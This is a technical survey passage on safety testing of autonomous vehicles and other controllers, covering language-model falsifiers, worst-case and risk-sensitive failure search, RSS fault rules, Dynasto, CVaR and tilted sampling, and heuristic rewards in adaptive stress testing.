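Statistical bounds can mislead in a similar way, because the share of the allowed set that leads to failure can be close to zero and still include the worst failure. Part-X, a method in the 2026 report, divides the allowed set into regions and estimates this share. One of its tests was an F-16 flight controller that must keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, starting from a range of angles. Part-X found no crash in ten runs, and both of its 95% confidence bounds on the failing share were zero to the precision printed. Several other tools, searching the same range of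 angles, each found a crash in all ten of their runs.

### A language model as the search method

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, replaced the optimiser with a language model. Their tool, LLM-Falsifier, gives the model the requirement in STL, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent attempts. For each attempt, it includes the robustness and the moment when the attempt came closest to failing, or failed by the most. The model proposes one new input, the simulator runs it, and the loop stops at the first violation.

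With GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the tool ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements, compared with the 2025 competition tools. On six of them it found a violation with its very first simulation in every run. The following selection shows how uneven the results were, with the average number of simulations per successful run:

| Requirement | FReaK | LLM-Falsifier | Random search |
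|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed stays at or below 120 | 4.8 | 1.0 | none found |
| Magnet follows a set path | 192.3 | 1.0 | none found |
| Magnet settles after its target moves | 2.0 | 97.0 (1 run of 10) | 38.6 |
| Gearbox holds first gear | 8.7 | none found | 923 (1 run of 10) |
| Steam pressure stays in its band | 45.1 | none found | none found |

LLM-Falsifier had at most 100 simulations per run, while the competition tools had 1,500, so the comparison understates how often LLM-Falsifier might succeed with more simulations.

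Meaningful names explain much of its success. When Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a smaller model only numbered inputs and robustness values, it needed about 25 simulations on average to break the speed limit and failed in one run of ten. When the prompt named the throttle, brake and speed and stated the requirement, it needed 1.4 on average. The names let a model use information from its training, such as that full throttle and no braking will make a car go fast. They don't explain everything, though, because the smaller model also solved the magnet's path at the first attempt with only numbered inputs. Some regular pattern of values may be enough there, and random search would rarely produce one.

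The tool did badly where names gave little help or the robustness stayed flat. Gears come in whole numbers, so many different inputs give exactly the same robustness, and the model has no way to rank them by how close they are to a violation. The tool is also slow, at about 82 seconds per attempt on the gearbox car with GPT-5-mini, so it makes most sense when each simulation also takes a long time.

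A similar tool, GLLMPro, used the larger GPT-5 in the 2026 competition. In all ten runs, its first simulation also broke the speed limit. Neither tool then searches for the highest speed.

### The case for searching by harm

The argument for worst-case search assumes that probability models are least reliable for rare events, that testers want to prevent harm, and that some disturbances are deliberate.

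A small error in a probability model can greatly distort its estimates of rare events. Suppose a tester models sensor errors with a bell curve, and the true standard deviation is 1.2 times the assumed one. Errors beyond one assumed standard deviation then occur 40% of the time instead of 32%. Errors beyond five occur about 54 times as often as the model predicts, though recordings will rarely reveal the mistake.

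Even without probabilities, the tester still needs to know about rare events. Someone has to decide whether a front car can brake at 8 or 10 m/s², and the table above shows how much depends on that choice. The task is easier in one respect, because the tester needs to know only where the range ends, not how often each value occurs. Physics can sometimes supply the limit, as tyre grip does for braking, but no comparable limit stops another driver from steering into oncoming traffic.

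The failure that does the most harm when it occurs is not always the one that causes the most harm overall. In the running example, D contributes twice as much to the expected loss as the pile-up E, so an engineer who can fix only one of them would prevent more harm by fixing D.

The worst case can also fail to distinguish a good policy from a bad one. If the set allows an oncoming lorry to swerve across the road at the last moment, the worst case for both policies is the same head-on crash. The comparison is informative only if the tester shrinks the set until the better policy's worst case can be less harmful.

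The best argument for searching for the most harmful outcome comes from deliberate disturbances. Someone who wants to fool a car's sensors will choose whatever works, so a tester can learn very little from how often that disturbance occurs in ordinary traffic. The natural set to search is then everything the attacker can do. This reasoning does not apply to ordinary driving, where other road users are generally trying to avoid a crash. Li and colleagues place malicious attacks outside the normal conditions a driving system is designed for, and would test such abnormal conditions separately with specialised techniques.

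### Crashes that the tested car did not cause

The main objection to worst-case search is that it returns crashes that are implausible or that no driver could have avoided. Li and colleagues gathered counts from several studies that had checked who was to blame:

| How the tests were generated | Crashes found | Not attributable to the tested car |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts, other cars at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
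| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (78.6%) |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32.3%) |
| Random starts, CARLA Leaderboard | 104 | 25 (24.0%) |
| Other cars controlled by reinforcement learning | 256 to 290 | 5.9% to 36.7% |

AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz are tools that generate difficult traffic, and the CARLA Leaderboard is a public benchmark for driving systems. The shares vary widely, so the problem depends heavily on how a search controls the other vehicles. These figures cover crashes of any kind. A search that also rewards violent impacts would presumably favor reckless driving by the other cars even more.

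Li and colleagues call a driving system's failure a *false rejection* if the system could not have passed the test under its normal operating conditions. Engineers who try to fix such a failure waste their time or make the car so cautious that it stops for no reason.

The tester can restrict the set to plausible behaviour by capping how hard other cars accelerate, or by requiring them to obey traffic law. Corso and colleagues describe a softer version that lets other drivers break the rules but penalises the search when they do. Strict limits exclude some things real drivers do, such as running stop signs. Li and colleagues argue that a crash with such a driver should not count against the tested car. That seems too generous if the other car was visible for several seconds and the tested car had room to brake.

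The other reply is to check whether the tested car could have avoided the crash. A tester can replay the same disturbances with a different driving policy, called a reference controller. If the reference controller gets through safely, the crash was avoidable. If it also crashes, the tester has learned little, because a better controller might still have avoided the crash. Li and colleagues note that finding a safe response can be as hard as designing the driving system.

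The replay must also give the reference controller only the information that the tested car had at each moment. Otherwise the replay is unfair, because a controller that knows in advance when the other car will swerve can brake before a real driver would have any reason to.

Li and colleagues propose avoiding much of this difficulty with short scenarios in which the tested car has to give way, such as when it joins a main road. The other vehicles then only need to follow traffic rules. In the simplest scenarios, with a single conflict between two cars, the tester can calculate the hardest case in which the tested car can still respond safely.

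### A formal rule for who is at fault

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) offers a more general way to separate the tested car's mistakes from other people's. Researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, published it in 2017. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give you, and do not insist on it.
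- Be careful where you cannot see far.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

For one car following another, RSS defines a minimum safe distance:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\,\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,\tau^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\,\tau)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\right).$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\tau$ is the rear car's response time, during which it may still accelerate at up to $a$. The rear car must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car may brake at up to $b_{\max}$.

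Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 1 second, $a$ is 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ is 4 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ is 8 m/s². While responding, the rear car covers 21 metres and speeds up to 22 m/s. It then needs $22^2/8 = 60.5$ metres to stop. The front car stops in $20^2/16 = 25$ metres. The safe distance is therefore

$$21 + 60.5 - 25 = 56.5 \text{ metres}.$$

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must make the *proper response*, which is to accelerate no faster than $a$ during the response time and then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder. A rear car that kept its distance until then and responds properly cannot hit a front car that brakes no harder than the assumed limit.

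Under RSS, either driver can be at fault for the same collision, depending on how the gap between the cars arose. In the earlier braking example, the rear car does not accelerate while it reacts, and it brakes at 6 m/s². If the front car may brake at 8 m/s², the RSS distance is 28.3 metres, so a gap of 20 metres is too short. The rear car would be at fault if it had closed the gap to 20 metres itself, but the front car would be at fault if it had just cut in at that distance.

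Whether a cut-in counts as reckless under RSS depends on the values chosen. If the rear car must brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 in the 56.5-metre calculation, the safe distance falls to 36.3 metres. A cut-in at 45 metres, reckless under the original values, would then be acceptable. RSS is itself a small worst-case analysis in which the braking limits define the allowed set. Testers also use RSS to score danger and build it into search rewards.

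### Dynasto: rewarding only valid crashes

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) includes a validity check in the reward. The tested car shares a simulated two-lane highway with one other car, which a reinforcement learning agent controls. At each step the agent can change lane, speed up, slow down, or keep its lane and speed.

A crash is *invalid* if the agent's car cut in or braked without leaving a safe distance, or if it accelerated into the back of the tested car. The agent earns up to one point per step for getting closer than the safe distance, and 30 points if the episode ends in a valid crash. After an invalid crash, it loses one point for every 5 metres by which its manoeuvre fell short of the safe distance.

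Humeniuk and colleagues define a safe distance leniently. Instead of the RSS formula, they use one that assumes both cars can brake equally hard and the tested car reacts in 0.2 seconds. With both cars at 20 m/s, it gives 9 metres, compared with 56.5 metres in the RSS calculation above. Some crashes that count as valid under their definition would be the other driver's fault under RSS with the numbers used above.

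The search first trains the agent to cause valid crashes from a narrow range of starting positions. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates promising candidates, then varies the starting positions, speeds, headings and lanes. It replays the agent's recorded actions in each new setting, while the tested car reacts to what happens in that setting.

Humeniuk and colleagues tested two small learned driving policies, allowing 4,000 test executions per run and repeating each experiment at least ten times. They report finding 60% to 70% more valid failures than the learning agent found alone, although their detailed results show a gain of about 78% for one policy. An older agent, rewarded for any crash whether valid or not, found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm whose actions were fixed in advance rather than chosen in response to the tested car.

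They then grouped the roughly 200 distinct failures of each policy into about 12 patterns. In some, the tested car changed lanes into a neighbouring car or merged with too little room. In others, it failed to brake when the car ahead slowed down. Manual inspection of the recordings confirmed that the tested car's unsafe behaviour caused the failures, which gives engineers something to fix.

The simulator is two-dimensional and each scene has only two vehicles, so the gains may not carry over to real traffic. Dynasto finds crashes that the tested car should have avoided, but it does not search for the most harmful ones, because the 30-point bonus is the same at any impact speed. Humeniuk and colleagues list a better treatment of severity as future work.

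## Risk-sensitive failures: weighing severity against probability

In the running example, the most-likely failure is the light touch B and the worst case is the pile-up E. Neither search returns the high-speed crash D, which contributes most to the expected loss. To find failures like D, a tester needs an objective that depends on both severity and probability. Finance and control engineering offer several, called *risk measures*, which turn the whole distribution of losses into a single number.

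### Four risk measures

*Expected loss* is the average loss over all episodes:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[L] = \sum_{\mathbf{x}} p(\mathbf{x})\, L(\mathbf{x}).$$

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, splits expected harm into the probability of failure, the probability that a failure causes harm, and the average severity of that harm. In the running example every failure does some harm, so the product is 0.011 × 1 × 8.45 = 0.093. Each factor needs its own evidence, and the product leaves out harm that occurs without any failure, such as harm from misuse.

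One loss of 200 and 200 losses of 1 contribute equally to expected loss. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. They find the worst case too strict, because a car can only guarantee that it never crashes by not driving. The remaining measures lie between expected loss and the worst case.

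*Value at risk* (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the smallest loss that episodes exceed with probability at most $\alpha$:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(L) = \min\{z : P(L > z) \le \alpha\}.$$

For $\alpha$ = 1%, VaR equals 1 in the running example, because only 0.3% of episodes have a loss above 1. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, points out that VaR limits how often bad outcomes occur but gives no information about how bad they are. If the loss from the pile-up rose from 200 to two million, VaR would still be 1.

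*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the mean loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. The worst 0.1% consists of all of E, all of D and a fifth of C's probability, so

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.1\%} = \frac{0.0001 \times 200 + 0.0004 \times 100 + 0.0005 \times 10}{0.001} = 65.$$

| Worst fraction $\alpha$ | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 9.2 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 65 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 200 |

With $\alpha$ = 100%, CVaR is the expected loss of 0.093. As $\alpha$ shrinks, CVaR approaches the worst-case loss, which it reaches at $\alpha$ = 0.01% because that is the probability of E.

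*Entropic risk* has no cut-off. It gives large losses exponentially more weight, as in the formula from *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021):

$$\rho_\beta(L) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\beta L}\big].$$

This kind of average moves from the expected value towards the largest possible value as $\beta$ grows from zero (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026, *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*). In the running example, the average is 0.43 at $\beta$ = 0.02, 24 at 0.05 and 108 at 0.1.

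### What a sensible measure should satisfy

Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency that demands a deposit before a robot goes into service, to cover whatever costs the robot may cause. The size of the deposit is the robot's risk. They assume that all costs are in money and propose six axioms:

- *Monotonicity*: if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
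- *Translation invariance*: a certain extra cost of $100 raises the deposit by $100.
- *Positive homogeneity*: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- *Subadditivity*: two robots together never need a larger deposit than the two would need separately, because one may do well when the other does badly.
- *Comonotone additivity*: if the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, their deposits simply add up.
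- *Law invariance*: the deposit depends only on how probable each cost is, and not on which events lead to it.

| Measure | Axioms it breaks |
|---|---|
| Expected loss, CVaR, worst case | None |
| VaR | Subadditivity |
| Entropic risk | Positive homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity |
| Mean plus a multiple of the variance | All except translation invariance and law invariance |

Majumdar and Pavone's table lists only law invariance for the mean-variance measure. The measure also satisfies translation invariance, since adding a fixed cost raises the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged.

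A risk measure that breaks an axiom can lead to strange decisions. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers under the same four equally likely conditions. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. Mean plus variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimises this measure would pick the second, even though its cost is never lower in any condition and is higher in one.

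VaR can hide a risk that appears when robots operate together. Suppose each of two independent trucks has a 0.8% chance of a crash that causes a loss of 100. The VaR at 1% is zero for each truck but 100 for the pair, because the chance that at least one of them crashes is about 1.6%.

Entropic risk depends on the unit of loss. Doubling every loss in the running example raises the risk from 0.43 to 13.9 at $\beta$ = 0.02, so a tester who changes the unit must also rescale $\beta$.

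These axioms probably matter less to a tester than to a planner's designer, because the tester only uses the measure to decide which failures to examine. Majumdar and Pavone themselves question whether subadditivity and comonotone additivity make sense for low-level control. But the dependence on units is a practical problem for testers, since severity scales for crashes are often arbitrary.

### Turning a risk measure into a set of failures

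Engineers need specific failures to examine as well as a risk value. CVaR and entropic risk each have a corresponding reweighted disturbance model from which testers can sample trajectories.

For CVaR, the tester keeps the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, discards the rest and divides the remaining probabilities by $\alpha$ so that they add up to 1. CVaR is the ordinary expected loss under this new model. It is also the highest expected loss under any model $q$ that makes no trajectory more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as $p$ does:

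$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \max_{q \,\le\, p/\alpha} \mathbb{E}_q[L].$$

Simeone derives the equivalent result for utilities, where the worst outcomes are the lowest and the maximum becomes a minimum.

For entropic risk, the new model multiplies each probability by $e^{\beta L}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$q_\beta(\mathbf{x}) \propto p(\mathbf{x})\, e^{\beta L(\mathbf{x})}.$$

This operation is called *exponential tilting*. As *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) sets out, the tilted model solves a similar maximisation, in which a penalty replaces the strict limit on $q$:

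$$\rho_\beta(L) = \max_q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_q[L] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \Big\}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $q$ departs from $p$. Entropic risk is therefore the expected loss under a reweighted model minus a penalty for the reweighting. At $\beta$ = 0.02, the expected loss under the tilted model is 1.41 and the penalty is 0.98, so the entropic risk is 0.43.

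The following table shows the share of each failure type among the failures a tester would draw. The top row uses the disturbance model with no weight on severity.

| How the tester draws failures | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By probability alone | 73% | 23% | 4% | 1% |
| From the worst 1% | 70% | 25% | 4% | 1% |
| From the worst 0.1% | 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| From the worst 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
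| Tilted, $\beta$ = 0.01 | 64% | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Tilted, $\beta$ = 0.022 | 35% | 14% | 16% | 35% |
| Tilted, $\beta$ = 0.05 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 3% | 97% |

A tester who draws ten failures from the worst 0.1% can expect about four high-speed crashes. Tilting is less useful here, because D never makes up more than about 16% of the failures at any $\beta$. The exponential weight grows so fast that E overtakes D before D overtakes B. Harmless episodes also still account for 98% of all draws at $\beta$ = 0.022, so the tester would have to restrict sampling to failures.

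A real simulator doesn't provide a list of trajectories to reweight, so testers can instead use *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), which makes a small random change to the current disturbances, runs the simulator and compares $p\,e^{\beta L}$ before and after. If the new value is higher, the sampler accepts the change. Otherwise, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old. Over many steps, it visits each trajectory in proportion to its weight. MCMC uses only ratios, so testers don't have to calculate the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To sample for CVaR, they first have to estimate where the worst fraction begins.

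An agent that chooses disturbances one at a time also needs a risk measure that can be computed step by step, because reinforcement learning usually calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow it. Rosas and colleagues show that both expected loss and entropic risk allow this when losses add up over time. CVaR of the total loss generally does not. Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which a plan meets a CVaR limit from every state it can reach after one step, yet breaks the same limit at the start. They recommend applying a risk measure afresh at each step, but concede that the result is harder to interpret. A tester who samples whole trajectories avoids the problem.

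### Why a weighted sum never returns D

A tester who wants a single failure might add a severity bonus to the AST reward and look for the failure with the highest score

$$\log p(\mathbf{x}) + w\,L(\mathbf{x}).$$

It seems natural to expect B at a small weight $w$, E at a large one, and C and D somewhere in between. The scores show otherwise:

| Weight $w$ | B | C | D | E | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
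| 0.01 | −4.82 | −5.89 | −6.82 | −7.21 | B |
| 0.022 | −4.81 | −5.77 | −5.62 | −4.81 | B and E level |
| 0.03 | −4.80 | −5.69 | −4.82 | −3.21 | E |

The answer jumps from B to E at a weight of about 0.022, and no weight returns D. On a graph of log-probability against loss, all points with the same score lie on a straight line that slopes down at rate $w$. The highest-scoring failure is the last one this line touches as it slides upwards, so the search can never return a failure that lies below the line joining two others, such as D.

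D lies below the line joining B and E. A failure on that line with D's loss of 100 would have a probability of about 0.0009, more than twice D's 0.0004. B or E therefore scores higher than D whatever the weight. The same is true of C, which also lies below the line.

Changing the objective can help where tuning the weight more finely cannot. If the tester replaces $L$ with $\log L$, a weight of 1 ranks failures by probability times loss, and D comes first. Each of the four failures then ranks first at some weight: B below about 0.5, C from about 0.5 to 0.8, D from 0.8 to 2, and E above 2. The tester could also search for the most probable failure with a loss of at least 50, which is D, or run a multi-objective search that keeps several failures with different trade-offs between probability and loss.

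Sampling from $p\,e^{wL}$ uses the same score but can still draw D. At a weight of 0.022, D scores 0.82 less than either B or E, so the sampler draws it $e^{-0.82} \approx 0.44$ times as often as either of them, whereas a maximiser would discard it.

### Dawson and Fan's risk-adjusted cost

Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, put this kind of sampling to work. They score a disturbance $y$ against a design $x$ by its *risk-adjusted cost*:

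$$J_r(x, y) = J(x, y) + \log p(y),$$

where $J$ is the simulated cost. This is the weighted sum with $w$ = 1. Instead of maximising it, they draw disturbances from $p(y)\,e^{J(x,y)}$, the tilted model with $\beta$ = 1. (The paper prints "arg min" when it describes the search that sampling replaces, but the objective calls for a maximum.)

The effect of a weight of 1 depends on the units of $J$. In the F-16 example, a cost of 15 or more indicates a crash. A flight with a cost of 15 therefore gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the weight of an equally probable flight with a cost of 5. In the running example, where losses go up to 200, a weight of 1 would make the sampler draw E almost every time.

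Dawson and Fan also wanted to repair the designs they tested. A repaired design tends to fail in new ways, which makes the old failures a poor guide, so their algorithm alternates between the two tasks:

1. Draw a population of designs and a population of disturbances, five or ten of each, from their starting distributions.
2. Use MCMC to move the designs towards a low average cost against the current disturbances.
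3. Pick the best design, and use MCMC to move the disturbances towards a high risk-adjusted cost against it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for between 10 and 100 rounds.

Two kinds of MCMC were tried. One makes purely random changes. The other also uses the gradient of the cost, which measures how a small change in each disturbance would affect the cost. Computing this gradient requires a differentiable simulator.

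The test problems included drone swarms flying through uncertain wind, robots searching for hidden robots, and power grids in which each transmission line had a 5% chance of failing. Dawson and Fan compared their method with two baselines. *Domain randomisation* optimises a design against randomly drawn disturbances. *Adversarial gradient descent* alternates between improving the designs and making the disturbances worse, using only local steps. They then ran each finished design on 100,000 random disturbances to see whether the predicted failures covered the worst results.

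On the swarm and power-grid problems, both baselines found no failures left in the design, although the random tests revealed a long tail of them. On the search problem, adversarial gradient descent found useful failures and domain randomisation did not. Only the sampling method predicted the worst-case performance accurately. Domain randomisation sometimes produced designs with a lower average cost, and Dawson and Fan suggest mixing random cases with predicted failures during repair.

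These results are stronger evidence for sampling than for the particular balance between severity and probability. Adversarial gradient descent maximised the same risk-adjusted cost, so the difference in results comes from how the methods searched. The comparison did not include a version with a different severity weight or no severity term.

Using gradients led to costs up to ten times lower than random changes did and needed up to half as many rounds, though each run took two to three times as long. Dawson and Fan also prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the number of steps per round grows only with the square of the number of parameters. But the full bound in their appendix contains a factor that can be very large, $e^{40LR^2}$, where $L$ limits how sharply the cost can curve and $R$ is the radius of the region in which the starting distribution may be irregular. When $L$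 and $R$ are both 1, the factor is about $2 \times 10^{17}$.

### A gentler weight on severity

The follow-up cut back the role of severity. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, argue that looking only for the most severe or the most likely failure gives an incomplete picture and leads to more conservative behaviour. They draw disturbances from

$$p(y)\, e^{-[J^* - J(x,y)]_+},$$

where $J^*$ is the cost at which an episode counts as a failure. Below that threshold, the weight falls quickly as an episode gets further from failing. Above it, the function $[\cdot]_+$ levels off, so even the most severe failure gets at most $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of one at the threshold.

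This prevents a single extreme outcome from dominating the sample, but it also removes most of the preference for severe failures, so the result is closer to sampling failures by probability alone. With the threshold at a loss of 1 in the running example, D would make up about 7% of the failures drawn, compared with 40% in the worst 0.1%.

The new version also handled policies that steer by camera images. Dawson and colleagues repaired a highway-driving policy in simulation, then tried it on a car one-tenth the normal size:

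| Policy | Failures in simulation (1,000 trials) | Failures on the small car (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 25% |
| Repaired | 0.6% | 5% |

The improvement in simulation is clear. On the car, the original policy failed five times and the repaired one once, but two equally safe policies would produce a split at least this favourable to the repaired one about 9% of the time. The original policy also failed nearly six times as often on the car as in simulation, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The simulator evidently does not reproduce some of the causes of failure on the real car, and changing the severity weight cannot correct for that.

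### Severity as a value judgement

Someone has to decide how much worse a pile-up is than a high-speed crash. In the running example the ratio is 2. If it were above 4, E would contribute more to the expected loss than D. A simulator can calculate Warner and colleagues' measure, squared impact speed, but it does not depend on how many people are in the vehicles or whether the truck hits a car or a pedestrian.

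Safety standards do not settle how to weigh severity against probability. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) describes how ISO 21448, a standard for driver assistance and automated driving, treats severity. In the standard's hazard analysis, engineers set aside a dangerous behaviour if each hazard it creates is either generally controllable or harmless. It lists several grounds for accepting the remaining risk, such as reducing it as far as reasonably possible or showing that the system prevents more harm than it causes, and these can lead to different limits. Its example criterion counts events and ignores their severity, requiring that an emergency braking system brake without cause no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

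Leaving severity out is still a judgement about it, because it gives every failure the same loss. Stating a severity scale at least lets other people criticise it and rerun the analysis with their own numbers.

A tester can also make the search less sensitive to the loss scale by drawing failures from the worst 0.1% of episodes, since that set depends only on the order of the losses. If the pile-up's loss were 2,000 instead of 200, CVaR would rise, but C, D and E would still make up 50%, 40% and 10% of the failures drawn. This is useful because people may well agree on which crash is worse even if they cannot agree on how much worse. Tilting is more sensitive to the scale because its weights depend directly on the size of the losses.

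### Choosing the weight

Researchers often set the balance between severity and probability by hand. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) fixes in advance how much speed, sensor uncertainty and closeness to obstacles add to an event's severity. A second set of fixed constants makes the robot's failure predictor more risk-averse when sensors are uncertain or an obstacle is near. Together, these choices can change the weight on an event's severity by a factor of up to 16.

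Planners that use CVaR involve similar choices. *RiSE-Drive* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) ranks a car's possible paths by their average predicted outcome, minus 0.5 times the gap between that average and the mean of the worst 20%, and minus 0.1 times the variation between predicted futures. The complete system raised the score on a standard driving benchmark from 93.1 to 94.2, and the risk-sensitive ranking contributed 0.3 points of that gain. *RCSP* (2026) describes a robot planner that subtracts a multiple of CVaR from expected progress. Both planners use CVaR to choose actions, whereas a tester would use it to choose which failures to look for.

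The fraction $\alpha$ is easier to defend than $\beta$ or $w$ because it has a plain meaning. If a fleet makes 1,000 merges a day, the worst 0.1% is about one merge a day. An engineer can debate whether that is the right level of caution without knowing how the severity scale works. A value such as $\beta$ = 0.02 has no comparable interpretation. Some rewards that researchers call risk-sensitive contain no risk measure.

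The tester can report CVaR and the sampled failures at several levels instead of choosing one. This covers a wide range of attitudes to risk, because every measure that satisfies all six of Majumdar and Pavone's axioms is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. Majumdar and Pavone also propose learning a measure from how people judge risk in the same kind of task. This would replace an arbitrary choice with one based on data, although people may judge rare events badly.

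### Noise in the tail

CVaR at a small $\alpha$ depends on very few episodes. If a tester runs the example 10,000 times at random, the worst 0.1% is only ten runs, and the pile-up has about a 37% chance of not appearing. Estimates of CVaR would scatter around the true value of 65 with a standard deviation of about 26. RiSE-Drive uses even fewer numbers, computing its average over the worst 20% from two of ten predicted quantiles.

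Importance sampling can reduce the noise, but the tester needs to know roughly where the tail lies before sampling it efficiently. *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) combines importance sampling with a smoothed version of CVaR:

$$\min_t \Big\{ t + \frac{1}{\gamma\,\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_p\big[\log\big(1 + e^{\gamma(L - t)}\big)\big] \Big\}.$$

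$\alpha$ is again the worst fraction, and $t$ acts as the cut-off. The logarithm replaces a sharp corner at the cut-off with a curve, so episodes just below the cut-off also guide the search. A larger $\gamma$ makes the curve sharper. Without a correction, smoothing can overstate CVaR by up to $\log 2/(\gamma\alpha)$. At $\alpha$ = 0.1% and $\gamma$ = 10, this error can reach 69, more than the CVaR of 65 in the running example, so a small $\alpha$ needs a much larger $\gamma$.

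More runs cannot correct an inaccurate disturbance model. Dawson and Fan describe their method's need for a known disturbance distribution as a notable limitation, and suggest optimising against a range of distributions. CVaR already provides some protection of this kind, because it is the highest expected loss across all models that make no trajectory more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as assumed. In the running example, the expected loss therefore cannot exceed 9.2 if no trajectory is more than 100 times as likely as assumed.

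Small errors in the model can exceed that margin because they multiply over a trajectory. If the true probability of the disturbance is 10% higher than the modeled value at each of 50 timesteps, the trajectory is about 117 times as likely as modeled, and the bound no longer holds.

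## Heuristic rewards: guiding a search and changing its aim

Testers often guide the agent by adding terms called *heuristic rewards* to its reward, because it may never find a failure without them. A common one is the distance between a car and a pedestrian. Some heuristic rewards only help the agent reach a failure sooner, while others change which failure scores highest, sometimes without the tester intending it.

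### Why the likelihood reward needs help

Under the bare AST reward, every episode that runs out of time gets the same large penalty. Until the agent has seen a failure, the rewards of its episodes therefore differ only in how likely the disturbances are. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that this can lead the agent away from failures, because the reward at each step favours likely disturbances and a mature system fails only after a series of unlikely ones.

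Suppose a crash requires a pedestrian to accelerate hard for ten steps in a row. Until the agent finds the crash, each hard acceleration only loses it points. It therefore learns to let the pedestrian walk normally, and becomes less likely to find the crash as training goes on.

Researchers call a task with such rare feedback a *hard-exploration problem*. The standard example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must complete several unrewarded tasks to reach the next level.

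A distance score lets the agent learn which attempts were more promising. An episode in which the pedestrian passes one metre from the car scores better than one in which the pedestrian passes ten metres from it. Lee and colleagues write that a suitable miss distance can greatly speed up the search for this reason.

### The four terms of the reward

Koren and colleagues give a general AST reward with room for two heuristics. With the sign of the likelihood term corrected, it is

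$$R(s_t, x_t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s_t \text{ is a failure} \\ -\alpha - \beta f(s_t) & \text{if time runs out without a failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) - \eta\, h(s_t) & \text{at every other step.} \end{cases}$$

- $\alpha$ is the *failure penalty*, which the agent pays when an episode ends without a failure.
- $\beta f(s_t)$ is the *end-of-episode heuristic*, usually a distance from failure.
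- $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the *likelihood term*, which makes probable failures score higher than improbable ones.
- $\eta\, h(s_t)$ is the *per-step heuristic*, a score for each state along the way.

The penalties and heuristic weights vary a good deal. For a cart that balances a pole, Koren and colleagues use a penalty of 10,000 plus 1,000 times a normalised distance from the final state to a failure. For a car at a crosswalk, they use a penalty of 100,000 plus 10,000 times the final distance between car and pedestrian. They list Lee and colleagues' aircraft study with an infinite penalty and no heuristic, although that study's own formula includes a miss distance.

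When the tester measures the distance also matters. A pedestrian who brushes past the bumper and keeps walking may be several metres away when the episode ends, so the final distance does not reflect the near miss. Warner and colleagues instead use the smallest distance during the episode.

### Scores that apply only when nothing fails

With no discounting, an episode that ends in failure has a total reward of

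$$\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) - \eta \sum_t h(s_t).$$

An episode without a failure has the same two sums, with $\alpha + \beta f$ subtracted. The total for a failure includes neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$, so if the tester leaves out the per-step heuristic, a more likely failure always scores higher than a less likely one, however badly the end-of-episode score $f$ is chosen. A bad choice can still waste simulations by directing the agent towards near misses.

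This only helps if failures also score higher than harmless episodes. In one invented crash between a car and an automated truck, the *late cut-in*, the car keeps well away from the truck until the last moment, and the trajectory has a log-probability of −10. In another, the *close-following crash*, the car stays near the truck throughout, and the log-probability is −14. The late cut-in is $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely, so it should score higher.

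If the penalty is too small, as in the running example, the agent learns not to disturb the truck. If an uneventful drive has a log-probability of −1, the penalty must exceed 9, because that is the difference in log-probability between that drive and the late cut-in. A tester cannot calculate this difference before finding the most likely failure, which is presumably why the published penalties are so large.

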